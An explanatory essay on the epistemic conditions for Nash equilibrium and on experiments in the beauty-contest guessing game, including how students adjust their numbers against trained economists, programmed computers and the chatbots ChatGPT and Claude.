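When rationality leaves several choices open, players need some other reason to end up in equilibrium. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for the least that players would have to know. They concluded that in a two-player game, each must know the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects, where knowing something means assigning it a probability of one.

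If Ann knows what Bob expects her to do, and knows that he is rational, then everything she thinks he might do is a best response to that expectation. If Bob knows the same about Ann, the same is true of his beliefs about her. The two sets of expectations are therefore best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need endless layers of belief in each other's rationality, but each must know what the other expects.

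With three or more players, the conditions are much stricter. Everyone must know what everyone expects, know that everyone knows it, and so on. The players must also have a common prior, meaning they would all assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how players can miss the equilibrium otherwise. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt bets on the result. One bet pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't, and the other pays 2 for certain. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the risky bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt should take the safe one. But Matt may think the coins will match three times out of four, even though each coin on its own is equally likely to show either side. The risky bet is then worth 2.25, and he takes it. All three players are rational, this is common knowledge, and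 everyone knows what Matt believes, but they miss the equilibrium because they don't all know that everyone knows what he believes.

Aumann and Brandenburger accept that knowing each other's expectations is a lot to ask of players, but they think it can happen. A car buyer may know what statistics the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, and so know what the salesman expects. A person in the group of eight could similarly find out that the seven AIs expect the other players to average 35, and would then choose 14. All eight players would have responded rationally to their beliefs, but the result would not be an equilibrium because the AIs don't know that the person will choose 14.

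The conditions guarantee an equilibrium, but players can also reach one by chance without meeting them. Some theorists doubt that the conditions do much to justify equilibrium play. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, a survey of this literature, raises concerns about the common prior and other assumptions and expresses dissatisfaction with such justifications of Nash equilibrium.

In the beauty contest, a player who believes that everyone is rational, that everyone believes everyone is rational, and so on without end can rule out every choice except zero. The player can then work out that everyone will choose zero and that everyone expects this, without separate information about what the others expect.

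### Rational players who aren't cautious

The ladder depends on the assumption that rational players never make weakly dominated choices. Bernheim and Pearce's basic definition of rationality doesn't require this. If a player is certain that everyone else will choose 100, then choosing 80 is a best response, because it wins the same prize as choosing 66.7.

Bernheim illustrates the problem with a game that the economist Mark Machina suggested. Two players each name a positive whole number, and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, yet every number is rationalizable. A player can justify choosing 50 by being certain that the opponent will say 51, which the opponent can justify by expecting 52, and so on. Bernheim considers this degree of certainty implausible but not strictly irrational. He therefore supposes that players may make any mistake with some tiny probability, which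 leaves 1 as the only choice in Machina's game. Pearce likewise proposes a stronger test for players known to be "cautious" as well as rational.

Without caution, the case for zero becomes much weaker. Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, worked out what happens if players eliminate only strictly dominated choices, which always do worse than some alternative. No single number always does better than 100, but a random mix can. A player who chooses 99 with high probability, and otherwise picks a lower number at random, does better on average than with 100 whatever the others do. The first round therefore rules out 100, and each later round rules out the highest remaining number. In a large group choosing whole numbers, elimination stops after 99 rounds, leaving 1 and 0. On the ladder in the table, a player needs only twelve cuts to get below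 1.

If players can also choose fractions, the elimination removes only 100, because any lower number wins if everyone else chooses something very slightly higher. So, strictly speaking, common belief in rationality doesn't even rule out 80. Zero follows only if the players are also cautious, believe that the others are cautious, and so on.

The problem comes from the fixed prize, which makes a narrow win worth as much as a perfect guess. If players earn more the closer they are to the target, 80 always pays less than 66.7 in a large group, so the elimination works with strict dominance. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) used a two-player guessing game with such payoffs for this reason. But many experiments keep the fixed prize. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), for example, the winner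 of a three-player contest took £3. With a fixed prize, a number above zero does not prove that a player doubted the others' rationality.

### How many layers people use

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured how many levels of this reasoning people use, with ring games like Jin's that can be solved by strict dominance alone. In a ring of four, each player's payoff depends partly on the next player's choice, but the fourth player has one option that is best whatever anyone else does. The third player can choose by assuming that the fourth is rational. The second has to assume that the third is rational and believes the fourth is rational. The first has to assume that the second is rational and believes both of these things about the third.

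Kneeland's participants played two versions of the ring that differed only in the fourth player's payoffs, and they took each of the four positions in both. A rational person in the fourth position should switch options between the versions. Someone who also switches in the third position has evidently considered the fourth player's incentives, and switching in the second or first position shows still deeper reasoning. The method assumes that people who don't reason that far along the ring will ignore the change in payoffs, but it needs no assumption about what a level-0 player does.

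Of the participants, 93 percent were rational, 71 percent also believed that others were, 44 percent had a second layer of belief and 22 percent had at least a third. If people brought the same beliefs to a large beauty contest and were cautious, more than half of them could justify choosing numbers as high as 44.4. Only the top 22 percent would have to stay below about 20. A four-player ring game can't test whether anyone has the eleven layers of belief needed to get below 1.

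These percentages may not carry over from one game to another. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, argue that the measured order of rationality can depend on the game. Chen and colleagues report that Cerigioni's team found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in beauty contests.

The percentages also depend on both what people believe and what they can work out. Chen and colleagues cite research by Amanda Friedenberg and others suggesting that some of Kneeland's participants who missed the equilibrium could reason well but didn't expect others to be rational. But they also describe an experiment by Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner in which people played without an opponent. Each participant chose both numbers in a two-player beauty contest that paid more for being closer to the target,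 and received the earnings of both players. The best plan was to choose zero twice, but 69 percent of participants did something else.

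## What people do when told they face experts or programmed machines

Researchers can separate people's ability to reason through a game from their beliefs about the other players by changing the opponent and keeping the game the same. In a number-guessing game, someone who knows the equilibrium but doubts that others will play it should choose a lower number when told that they are experts, whereas someone who hasn't worked out the equilibrium may not react at all. If researchers instead use a machine and announce its program, the player knows how the opponent will play. People who still choose badly probably find the best reply hard to work out.

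### Classmates, graduate students and random computers

Agranov and colleagues ran the two-thirds game with 329 undergraduates in classrooms at New York University and the University of British Columbia. Each student wrote a number on paper, sealed it in an envelope and got the envelope back at the end of the lecture, with $10 inside if the number had won. Every group had eight members.

In New York, 91 students played against classmates. Another 99 learned that eight economics graduate students "who have training in these types of games" had played a few days earlier, and that each undergraduate would replace one of them. Another 85 played against seven computers, each of which would pick any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability.

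Nobody saw an opponent's number before choosing, so any difference between the groups comes from what people were told about their opponent, not from what the opponent did. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version rather than individual students, but they had no reason to think the classes differed in ability.

| | Classmates | Graduate students | Random computers |
|---|---|---|---|
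| Students | 91 | 99 | 85 |
| Mean choice | 35.1 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Median choice | 33 | 27 | 33 |
| Standard deviation | 21.0 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| Chose 30 to 37 (level 1) | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Chose 20 to 25 (level 2) | 18% | 20% | – |
| Chose 13 to 16 (level 3) | 8% | 5% | – |
| Chose a number near zero | 0% | 10% | – |

The mean choice fell by 6.5 points against the graduate students. One student in ten chose a number below 1, which nobody had done against classmates. Those students presumably knew the reasoning that leads to such low numbers but would act on it only against a good enough opponent.

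The rest of the shift is small. The difference in medians is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, although the difference in levels among students at level 1 or above is. If students had placed the graduates exactly one level above themselves, as Agranov and colleagues assumed for their prediction, a student who chose 33 against classmates would have chosen 14 against the graduates. But a fifth of the students still chose a number between 30 and 37, and only one in twenty chose a number between 13 and 16.

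Playing against random computers barely changed the students' mean choice but greatly changed the spread. Because the computers choose at random, level 1 reasoning is best for every player. The best response is 31.8, but a player who forgets that their own number counts towards the average would calculate 33.3. Of the 85 students, 42 chose a number from 30 to 37. The most common choice was 33, made by 23 students, and only one chose 32, so hardly anyone seems to have allowed for their own number.

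The other 43 students missed an answer they could have found without predicting how anyone else thinks. Risk aversion doesn't explain their choices. A player wins either $10 or nothing (ties aside), so all players should choose the number with the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. Agranov and colleagues conclude that about half of these students cannot do a single step of reasoning in this game.

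That may be a little harsh. Because the average of seven random numbers varies between draws, the target typically lands about six points above or below its expected value. A student who chose 28 was only slightly less likely to win than one who chose the best number, and may have reasoned correctly and then rounded or hedged. With only one answer per student, we can't tell this from a guess.

### Replacing the computers one at a time

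The 54 students at British Columbia each gave eight answers, one for every mix of seven opponents, from all computers to all graduate students. A random draw decided which answer would count for payment. The average answer fell from 38.6 against seven computers to 30.8 against seven graduate students, or about one point for each computer replaced.

Hardly any student behaved like this average. About 43 percent lowered their numbers as graduate students replaced computers, sometimes leaving a number unchanged from one row to the next but never raising it. Another 44 percent raised and lowered theirs without any pattern.

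| Graduate students among the seven opponents | Mean of those who lowered their numbers | Mean of those without a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 1 | 31.3 | 42.9 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 21.7 | 46.8 |
| 6 | 19.2 | 45.9 |
| 7 | 16.2 | 45.4 |

Most of the remaining students wrote the same number in every row, and a couple raised their numbers.

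The students without a pattern moved by an average of 16 points from one row to the next, and more than three quarters of them changed direction at least six times, so they weren't staying near a favourite number. Their averages were fairly close to 50, the usual level-0 number. About the same share of students missed the answer against the random computers, which makes it more likely that most of those students were guessing too.

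The students who lowered their numbers chose 34.3 against seven computers, which was almost exactly right. Against seven graduate students they chose 16.2, which is two thirds of 24.3, as if they expected a trained economist to choose about 24. (Agranov and colleagues also give a figure of 14.8 for this belief, but the best response to seven players at 14.8 would be about 9.) So even the students who took the graduates' training into account expected them to choose a number close to the level-2 choice of 22, rather than play the equilibrium.

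Listing the opponents in order on a sheet may have prompted students to give their answers in descending order, though Agranov and colleagues reply that more than half didn't. This doesn't show that the others would have reacted as strongly without the prompt, but two comparisons with the New York students are reassuring. Those who faced only graduate students averaged 28.6, against 30.8 in the corresponding row of the sheet, and those who faced only computers averaged 34.3, against 38.6. Neither difference was statistically significant.

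The sheet had no row for classmates, so it can't show how a player who chooses 22 against ordinary people would choose against someone better. The theories of Agranov and colleagues and of Alaoui and Penta make different predictions about this.

The graduate students had played only among themselves, and the undergraduates knew this. A trained player who expects trained opponents has reason to choose a lower number than one who expects beginners. As Alaoui and Penta point out, the comparison with classmates therefore combines the effect of the opponents' ability with the effect of what those opponents expect. An AI that knows it is playing against people differs from these graduates, who expected opponents with the same training as themselves.

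### Opponents known by a label

Alaoui and Penta separated the two effects in an experiment with 120 students in Barcelona. The students played the 11–20 game, in which each further step of reasoning lowers the number a player chooses by one. The researchers labeled half of the students by their degree, either humanities or mathematics and sciences. The others took a half-hour test that included a code-breaking game and two puzzles about how perfectly rational people would divide money, and then learned whether they were in the "high" or "low" half.

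Every student played against someone with the same label and against someone with the other label. In a third version, the opponent's number came from a game between two students with the other label. For example, a science student might play against the number that a humanities student had chosen against another humanities student.

Both groups treated the science and high-scoring students as the stronger opponents and named lower numbers against them. In the third version, where the opponents had been playing each other, science and high-scoring students named higher numbers, so they must have thought that their weaker opponents would try harder against a strong player. Humanities and low-scoring students named essentially the same numbers whether a strong opponent was facing them or another strong player. The theory of reasoning limits predicts this for players who are already at their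 limit.

The tutorial that Alaoui and Penta gave to 80 of these students shows which of them had been at the limit of their own reasoning. Afterwards, students with the weaker label lowered their numbers by an average of 1.92, or nearly two steps of reasoning, against strong opponents who hadn't taken the tutorial, and by 0.85 against others with the same label. Students with the stronger label lowered theirs by 0.71 against others with the same label and showed no clear change against weaker opponents. The tutorial had the largest effect on students who believed they were facing someone better.

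In a second experiment, without the labels, 60 students with scores in the middle of the test's range heard nothing about their own results or their opponents'. This time the tutorial made no significant difference. Alaoui and Penta infer that people who know nothing about an opponent assume the opponent is less sophisticated than they are, so the limit of their own reasoning doesn't affect their choices.

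An announcement that the opponent is strong is therefore less powerful than it seems, because it brings people's own limits into play.

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, told players how their opponents had done on a standard intelligence test. At the University of Arizona, 780 students spent half an hour completing visual patterns, then played ten rounds of a beauty contest in groups of three, with a fraction of 0.7 and a prize of $6 a round. Each student knew whether they and the other two members of their group had scored in the top or bottom half of their session.

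In the first round, test scores made no difference. The top half chose 42.9 on average and the bottom half 43.6. A difference appeared as the students gained experience. In the last two rounds, all three members chose zero 29 percent of the time in groups of high scorers, 15 percent in mixed groups and 13 percent in groups of low scorers.

To measure how students reacted to each other, Gill and Prowse estimated their levels of reasoning relative to the previous round. A level-0 player repeats the group's last average, a level-1 player chooses 70 percent of it, and so on. High scorers adjusted to their opponents' ability, playing at an average level of 1.97 when both opponents were high scorers and 1.76 in mixed groups. Low scorers showed no clear adjustment. They played at 1.63 among themselves and 1.52 in mixed groups, a difference that could easily be chance.

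The students also watched their opponents play for ten rounds, so this effect can't be attributed to knowing the test results alone. The estimates account for the group's previous average, but Gill and Prowse acknowledge that they can't tell how students would have responded to the same history without knowing the test results.

The mixed groups also show that playing better doesn't always mean choosing lower numbers. High scorers in these groups chose numbers only 0.4 lower on average than low scorers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But they earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds because they were better at choosing the right number for each round.

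Georganas and colleagues found no such link between ability and adjustment. They had 116 students at Ohio State University take five short quizzes, including one on general intelligence and one on short-term memory. The students then played ten two-player games, each against three opponents: a participant picked at random, the one with the highest quiz score and the one with the lowest. Some players changed their strategy against the stronger opponent, but neither quiz scores nor levels predicted which players would.

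The Arizona result is the stronger of the two. That experiment had nearly seven times as many participants and a much longer test, and it compared the averages of large groups. Predicting which individuals will adjust is harder, especially when levels are as unstable as they were in some of the Ohio games. The failure to predict may therefore be due to noisy measurement rather than the absence of a link. But the Arizona link appeared over ten rounds with feedback, so it may be weak evidence about people who meet an opponent only once.

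The results conflict more sharply over weaker players, who reacted to strong opponents in Barcelona but not in Arizona. The difference between the games may explain this. In the 11–20 game used in Barcelona, a player who thinks the opponent will go one step further only has to subtract one. In the three-player beauty contest used in Arizona, a player with the same thought has to guess again what two other people will choose, then work out a fraction of an average that includes the player's own number.

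People may also have good reason to doubt that experts will play equilibrium strategies. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Reasoning backwards from the end implies that the first player should stop at once. Gill and Prowse report that when Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij ran the game at chess tournaments, 69 percent of first movers stopped immediately, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff, only 4 percent did, and none of them were grandmasters.

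Chess players seem to expect a high rating to make little difference to how someone plays a beauty contest. Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank asked some chess players who had played one to guess the target number among players of different ratings. Agranov and colleagues report that the guesses fell only weakly as the ratings rose.

### Machines with an announced program

The computers in the New York experiment chose numbers at random, which gave participants the simplest possible problem. In 2009, Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel scanned participants' brains during beauty contests against humans and against computers that also chose at random. As in New York, some participants chose differently against the two. Gill and Prowse add that playing against people activated brain areas that researchers associate with thinking about other minds. Random machines don't reason, so these results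 may not carry over to a machine that reasons about its opponent.

A machine that plays the equilibrium is harder to play well against, because the player has to find the equilibrium too. Georganas and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Giovanna Devetag and Massimo Warglien in which 67 people played three games against a computer that always made the equilibrium choice. Finding the best response took several steps of reasoning. People who could remember longer strings of digits found it more often, with a modest correlation of about 0.25. Doubts about the opponent can't easily explain this relationship, because the computer's program was fixed.

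Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and colleagues used robots in 2002 to find out why people are so generous in bargaining experiments. In their sequential game, one player proposed how to divide $5. If the other refused, the amount halved and the roles switched. After a second refusal, it halved again and the first player made a last proposal. The first player can expect to get nearly all of the final $1.25, so the second player should offer that much in the middle round and keep the other $1.25. The first player should open with an offer of about $1.25.

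People offered other people an average of $2.11. They offered 27 cents less, $1.84, to robots that they knew would play the equilibrium. After a lesson in reasoning backwards, their offers to the robots fell by another 62 cents, to $1.22. Since nobody needs to be fair to a robot, the 27-cent difference must reflect concern for fairness as well as doubt about the opponent. The effect of doubt alone was therefore probably smaller than 27 cents.

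The researchers also recorded which amounts people looked at, by hiding each one until the player moved the cursor to it. Before the lesson, people didn't look at the amounts in the order, or for as long, as reasoning backwards requires. This supports the view that most of them hadn't done the calculation, rather than that they had done it and rejected the result.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran got a different result in 2001 with a pricing game. Four firms set their prices at the same time, and each did best by charging more when the others charged more. Partway through, the experimenters announced a large cut in the money supply, which lowered the equilibrium price for everyone. With human rivals and profits stated in money terms, prices fell slowly, and the firms lost income in the meantime. When players faced computers whose responses they knew, prices adjusted much faster.

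When robots replaced human opponents, most of the error disappeared in the pricing game, but most of it remained in the bargaining game. In the pricing game, then, the main obstacle was evidently not working out the new price. A firm that expects its rivals to cut their prices slowly should cut its own slowly too, so a few confused players, or even the suspicion that some are confused, can slow everyone's price cuts.

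Training can make the calculation easier, as a 2006 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford shows. It used 16 two-player guessing games in which each player has a range of allowed numbers and a multiplier, and earns more the closer their number is to the multiplier times the opponent's number. If a player's multiplier is 0.7 and the opponent is a computer that always picks the middle of a range from 300 to 700, the player should expect 500 and choose 350. Agranov and colleagues report that trained participants who faced computers with a known strategy behaved as level-k theory predicts.

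Georganas and colleagues ran six guessing games of this type in Ohio with less preparation, giving participants shorter instructions and no test of whether they could work out a best response. Their students' choices exactly matched the level-k model's predictions much less often than those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's untrained participants, who had passed such a test. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs in one game so that a single choice was best whatever the opponent did, very few players made that choice, and the overall pattern of choices hardly changed.

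### Playing against oneself

Researchers can also remove doubt about the opponent by having one person play both sides. In *The one player guessing game*, Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020) had 80 participants in Berlin choose both numbers in a two-player contest and paid them more the closer each number was to the target. If one number is 50, the best value for the other is 25. But then the first number should drop to 12.5, and so on until both are zero.

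Only 25 of them chose zero twice, but this test is stricter than the one with random computers, where a single step was enough. Some of the others understood part of the problem. Participants who chose two numbers close together also tended to choose lower ones. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner use the size of the payment as a second, finer measure of understanding.

The same people then played against each other under the same payment rule. Zero is not a dominant choice in this version, because the best response is half the opponent's choice. Even so, 24 of the 25 who had solved the one-player game chose zero. The average choice was 13.5, and choosing about 9 would have earned the most, so zero was too low. The 25 solvers earned no more than the others, even though they predicted the other participants' choices better.

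These solvers behaved quite differently from the newspaper readers who knew the equilibrium but doubted the other readers. The Berlin participants had more reason to be confident because they knew their opponents had just worked on the same puzzle. They may also have stopped thinking once they had an answer that looked right.

Playing the one-player game first improved people's play in the two-player game. Half of the participants then chose zero, and the median choice was 2. Among 80 other people who hadn't played the one-player game, 29 percent chose zero and the median was 26. A change in what people thought of their opponents could also explain this difference, so Bosch-Rosa and Meissner asked 40 participants to predict the choices of people who hadn't played the one-player game. These predictions differed little from their predictions about people who had. Most of the improvement therefore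 seems to come from understanding the game better.

Other experiments have people play against their own earlier choices, which makes it hard for them to assume that their opponent is a less rational stranger. Agranov and colleagues describe an auction experiment by Asen Ivanov and colleagues in which about 40 percent of participants bid too much. When these participants later bid against their own past choices, about 80 percent failed to find the best response.

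*Who is Strategic?*, by Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016), describes a similar test in which participants first played twenty two-player guessing games against strangers. According to Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, they then had to repeat their earlier choices or find the best responses to them. The usual models, including equilibrium and level-k, fitted only 30 percent of the participants, but some of the others also played strategically in ways that these models do not capture. A few of the New York and British Columbia students whose answers looked random may likewise have followed a rule of their own, though it is hard to think of a sensible rule that would make a person change direction six times in eight answers.

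### How much of the gap is doubt

A tenth of students chose a number near zero against the graduate students, while none did so against classmates. This is the clearest sign that some students doubted their classmates' reasoning. If the classes were alike, about one student in ten could find the equilibrium but didn't play it against classmates. The estimate is based on about ten people, so the true share could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

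About half of the students couldn't respond sensibly even to machines that picked numbers at random, so they couldn't make use of information about an opponent's intelligence. In the mixed groups, students whose choices showed no pattern averaged 46.4 against seven random computers and 45.4 against seven trained economists.

Some people fall between these groups. They can reason a step or two and do react to a better opponent, but they choose numbers in the teens instead of zero. It is hard to tell whether they doubt their opponents or find the reasoning difficult. A student who chose 16 against the graduates may have been unable to reason any further, or may have understood the whole argument and still expected the graduates to choose 24. The results from Barcelona suggest that difficulty is a large part of the explanation, since a lesson with no information about the opponents moved the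 weaker students by nearly two steps.

Teaching doesn't remove students' doubts about their partners, however. Alaoui and Penta also matched students who had taken the tutorial with partners who had taken it too, so each knew that both had heard that perfectly rational players would name 11. Only 48 percent of the students with the stronger label and 55 percent of those with the weaker label named 11. Some of the others may not have understood the lesson, but those who did still had to wonder whether their partner had.

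Some players who seemed unable to compute the answer may have been unwilling to try. The classroom experiments took less than ten minutes, including instructions, and a player had one chance in eight of winning $10 if everyone was equally good. Half the players failed against the random computers, but that share would probably shrink with a larger prize or more time, since people reason further when more is at stake. The same players might also do better in a game with simpler arithmetic.

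These figures allow a rough prediction of how people will play against an AI they believe to be perfectly rational. If they react to it as the students reacted to trained economists, a little over two in five will choose a lower number than they would against a machine that picks at random. Perhaps a quarter of those will choose zero. Most of those who don't lower their number will choose about what they would have against anyone else.

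## The experiment with ChatGPT and Claude as opponents

In April 2024, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes, economists at the University of Edinburgh, ran an experiment that comes close to testing the prediction drawn from students' reactions to trained economists. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* describes how 72 students played a three-player beauty contest against other students and later against two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Half of the students chose a lower number against the chatbots than against other students, and about a quarter of that half chose zero.

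The results may agree with the prediction partly by luck, because every student played against the chatbots only after a long series of contests against people. Practice alone can lower the numbers people choose.

### The same students against people and chatbots

The prize was £3, and the students could choose only whole numbers. With three players, zero is still the only equilibrium, because if everyone chooses 1, a player who switches to 0 wins the whole prize.

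The students first played six versions of the contest against other people in their session. The versions had two or three players and used a fraction of either a half or two thirds. For three of these contests, the students then predicted what the other 17 people in the session had chosen by spreading 17 tokens over 20 ranges of numbers. Then they played against the chatbots. They had an on-screen calculator with a button for multiplying by two thirds, and they learned no results until the end.

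Barak and Costa-Gomes recruited mostly students in quantitative fields but avoided economics students. Only one participant had taken a course in economics or game theory, and five had come across the beauty contest or something like it.

For the chatbot contest, the students reread the same rules and were asked to suppose that their two opponents were "advanced language models", ChatGPT and Claude, but they weren't told which versions. The experimenters had given the problem to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier and used those two answers against all 72 students. By April 2024 both companies had released stronger models, so some students may have imagined better opponents than they faced.

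The students chose their numbers without seeing the chatbots' or each other's. Unless the order of the tasks caused it, a change in a student's numbers therefore had to be an information effect, meaning a response to what people hear about an opponent rather than to how the opponent plays. Agranov and colleagues had to compare different classes to measure such an effect, whereas this experiment compares each student's choices with their own, so differences in ability between groups can't distort the result.

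### How far the numbers fell

| | Against two students | Against two chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice | 29 | 23 |
| Standard deviation | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Students who chose zero | 3 (4.2%) | 11 (15.3%) |
| Mean choice of everyone else | 30.5 | 27.2 |

The fall in the mean and the rise in zero choices are both statistically significant. They are almost the same size as the changes in New York when undergraduates faced graduate students trained in economics instead of classmates. These students seem to have expected ChatGPT and Claude to play about as rationally as the undergraduates expected the graduate students to play.

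Half of the students (36) lowered their numbers, by an average of 18.2 points. About 38 percent (roughly 27) raised theirs, by an average of 7.3 points, and the rest didn't change. If each student who changed had chosen a direction by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly three times in ten. The evidence for an effect therefore lies mainly in the size of the changes, since the decreases were much larger on average than the increases.

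Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute most of the difference between the two means to the additional zeros. The share is closer to half, because the means differ by about 6 points with the zeros and still differ by 3.3 points without them. When they test only the students who never chose zero in either contest, the difference is just short of significance. That test leaves out 20 people, but at most 14 can have chosen zero, so zeros can't explain at least six of the exclusions.

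The number of students choosing zero rose from 3 to 11, which is a small base for conclusions about who chooses zero and why. The large majority, 61 students, chose a positive number against the chatbots. Their average was 27.2, close to the level-1 choice of 28.6 in a group of three.

### The students who could find zero

Barak and Costa-Gomes wanted to know whether the students who reacted to the chatbots were the ones who understood the game best. They classed a student as a strong reasoner if the student met three conditions:

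- The student chose zero in at least one of two contests for two players, where zero can't lose. Sixteen students did so, six of them in both contests.
- The student picked a winning number in a nine-player contest after seeing the eight other numbers, which a computer had drawn at random. Fifty-nine students managed this, including all sixteen who met the first condition.
- The student's number in the two-player contest with a fraction of two thirds made sense given the student's own predictions, meaning that it was no higher than the lowest number the student expected from anyone else. Seventeen students met this condition.

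Twelve students, or 16.7 percent, met all three.

In New York, about half of the students failed against the random computers. In the second condition of Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, 82 percent won once they could see the numbers, and 69 of the 72 won an easier version with only two opponents. Nearly everyone who had the calculator could do the arithmetic. In the real contest, most of them either lacked a good idea of what the others would choose or did not think to follow the argument further.

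Any student who chose zero in the two-player contest with two thirds automatically meets the third condition, because nobody can predict a number below zero. The twelve students who chose zero there are the same twelve whom Barak and Costa-Gomes count as strong reasoners, so that one choice is enough to identify the group.

This matters because the next comparison also concerns choices of zero. A student who had picked up the idea that zero is the clever answer, without seeing that the argument for it changes when a third player joins, would look like a strong reasoner and would also choose zero against the chatbots. But only three students in the whole experiment chose zero against two people, so at least nine of the twelve chose a positive number there and weren't choosing zero indiscriminately.

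It is hard to tell how many of the strong reasoners chose zero against the chatbots, because the reported figures are inconsistent. Barak and Costa-Gomes report that 35.7 percent of strong reasoners did, compared with 10 percent of the others. For this test they count 17 strong reasoners, the number who met the third condition, instead of 12. But 35.7 percent doesn't correspond to a whole number of people out of either 12 or 17 (it would fit 5 out of 14). They also write that strong reasoners made up 36.4 percent of the eleven students who chose zero, which is four people, but their breakdown of these strong reasoners' reasons includes six.

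| Possible count | Strong reasoners at zero | Other students at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 12 | 33% | 12% |
| Six of 12 | 50% | 8% |
| Six of 17 | 35% | 9% |

The last row is closest to the published percentages. In every version, strong reasoners chose zero at least about three times as often as the others, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. If being a strong reasoner made no difference, the chance that at least four of the 12 strong reasoners would be among the eleven students who chose zero would be about 8 percent. The chance of at least six would be about 0.2 percent. The published test, which compares groups of 17 and 55 students, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

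The direction of the effect matches what Alaoui and Penta's theory of reasoning limits would predict, because only a student who has already worked out that zero is the equilibrium can act on the belief that the opponent has worked it out too.

### Why eleven students chose zero

After the chatbot contest, the students explained their choice in their own words, without payment. Six of the eleven who chose zero wrote that the models could reach zero. Some of them expected the models to reason step by step, and others expected them to know similar puzzles already. Four students wrote about cooperation. They expected the models to choose zero so that all three players would share the prize, although many other numbers would also have this result if everyone chose the same one. The remaining student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

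Three of the six students who cited reasoning were strong reasoners, as were three of the four who cited cooperation. Misunderstanding the game evidently doesn't explain why students thought of the chatbot as cooperative.

Expecting a model to recognise the beauty contest and give the textbook answer is slightly different from expecting it to reason well. A model that gives the textbook answer chooses zero, the equilibrium strategy, whoever its opponents are.

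Six of the 72 students, about 8 percent, chose zero, the equilibrium number, and explained their choice by the models' ability to find it. This is the most direct evidence from the experiment on whether people play equilibrium strategies against an AI they believe to be rational. But 8 percent is not the share of believers who do so, because Barak and Costa-Gomes report reasons only for the students who chose zero, and we don't know how many of the other 61 thought the chatbots were rational. A student who chose 20 may have been sure that the chatbots would reason perfectly but unable to work out what number they would choose. Another may have expected them to imitate ordinary people.

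The students also gave their reasons after choosing, in answer to a question about playing chatbots, so it would have been odd not to mention the chatbots. A student who had simply come to understand the game better by then could have given the same explanation.

### Practice as a rival explanation

In three of the four sessions, the students played the three-player contest against people in the fourth or fifth round, after some practice. In the remaining session, they played it first. If practice lowers the numbers people choose, this session should show the largest fall from the contest against people to the one against chatbots.

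Without the 18 students in one session, the mean falls by 4.1 points instead of about 6, and the fall is no longer statistically significant. The two figures imply that the mean in that session fell by about 12 points, almost three times as much as in the others.

The loss of significance alone would mean little, because a smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect. But the fall also shrank by a third, which the smaller sample doesn't explain in the same way. This could still be chance, since the omitted session had only 18 students.

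The rise in zero choices is more robust. In the other three sessions, 3 of the 54 students chose zero against people and 9 did against chatbots, though this difference also falls just short of significance.

Barak and Costa-Gomes suggest that by the fourth or fifth round the students had probably learned all they would from thinking about the game, but earlier evidence makes this doubtful. In 2003, Roberto Weber had people play a beauty contest ten times without telling them any results, and the numbers they chose still fell. Runco (2012), in *Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback*, estimated these players' levels of reasoning in each round. Most players either stayed at the same level between rounds or moved up by one or two, and players at levels 0 and 1 were the most likely to move up. Depth of reasoning generally kept rising as people repeated the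 task, and nothing in Runco's account suggests that it stops at round five.

Practice may have less effect when people play in pairs. Grosskopf and Nagel found no downward trend in students' choices over ten rounds when pairs received no feedback, although a quarter of those students were choosing zero by the end.

The students without feedback also treated the two-player game and the larger one alike, choosing much the same numbers when they moved from one to the other. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students had no feedback either, and they had played both kinds of contest before they faced the chatbots. A student who worked out in a late two-player round that choosing zero can't lose could have gone on to choose it in a larger contest, where zero can lose.

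The prediction task may also have influenced the students' choices. Between their last contest against people and the one against chatbots, they estimated what 17 others had chosen. Making those estimates may well lead someone to think a step further in the next contest, whoever the opponent is.

The usual remedy is to have half of the participants play against the chatbots first. A second contest against people at the end would also have helped, since a return to higher numbers would suggest that the chatbots, rather than practice, had lowered them. The experiment did neither, so it gives fair evidence that more people choose zero against chatbots, but rather weak evidence that everyone else chooses lower numbers too.

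### Two opponents who give the same answer

Both chatbots chose 50. Claude's response gave the highest possible target as 67 if Claude chose 100 and about 44 if it chose 0, then described 50 as a balance between too high and too low. ChatGPT's response used the name of a different game, the centipede game, for the idea of picking a number near the middle of the range. Neither response included the step of taking two thirds of 50, and the target would be 50 only if the average were 75.

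In their question to the models, the experimenters mentioned only two "other anonymous players" and gave no hint that one was a person and the other a chatbot. A student who pictured the models adjusting their play to a human opponent was therefore wrongly assuming they had that information.

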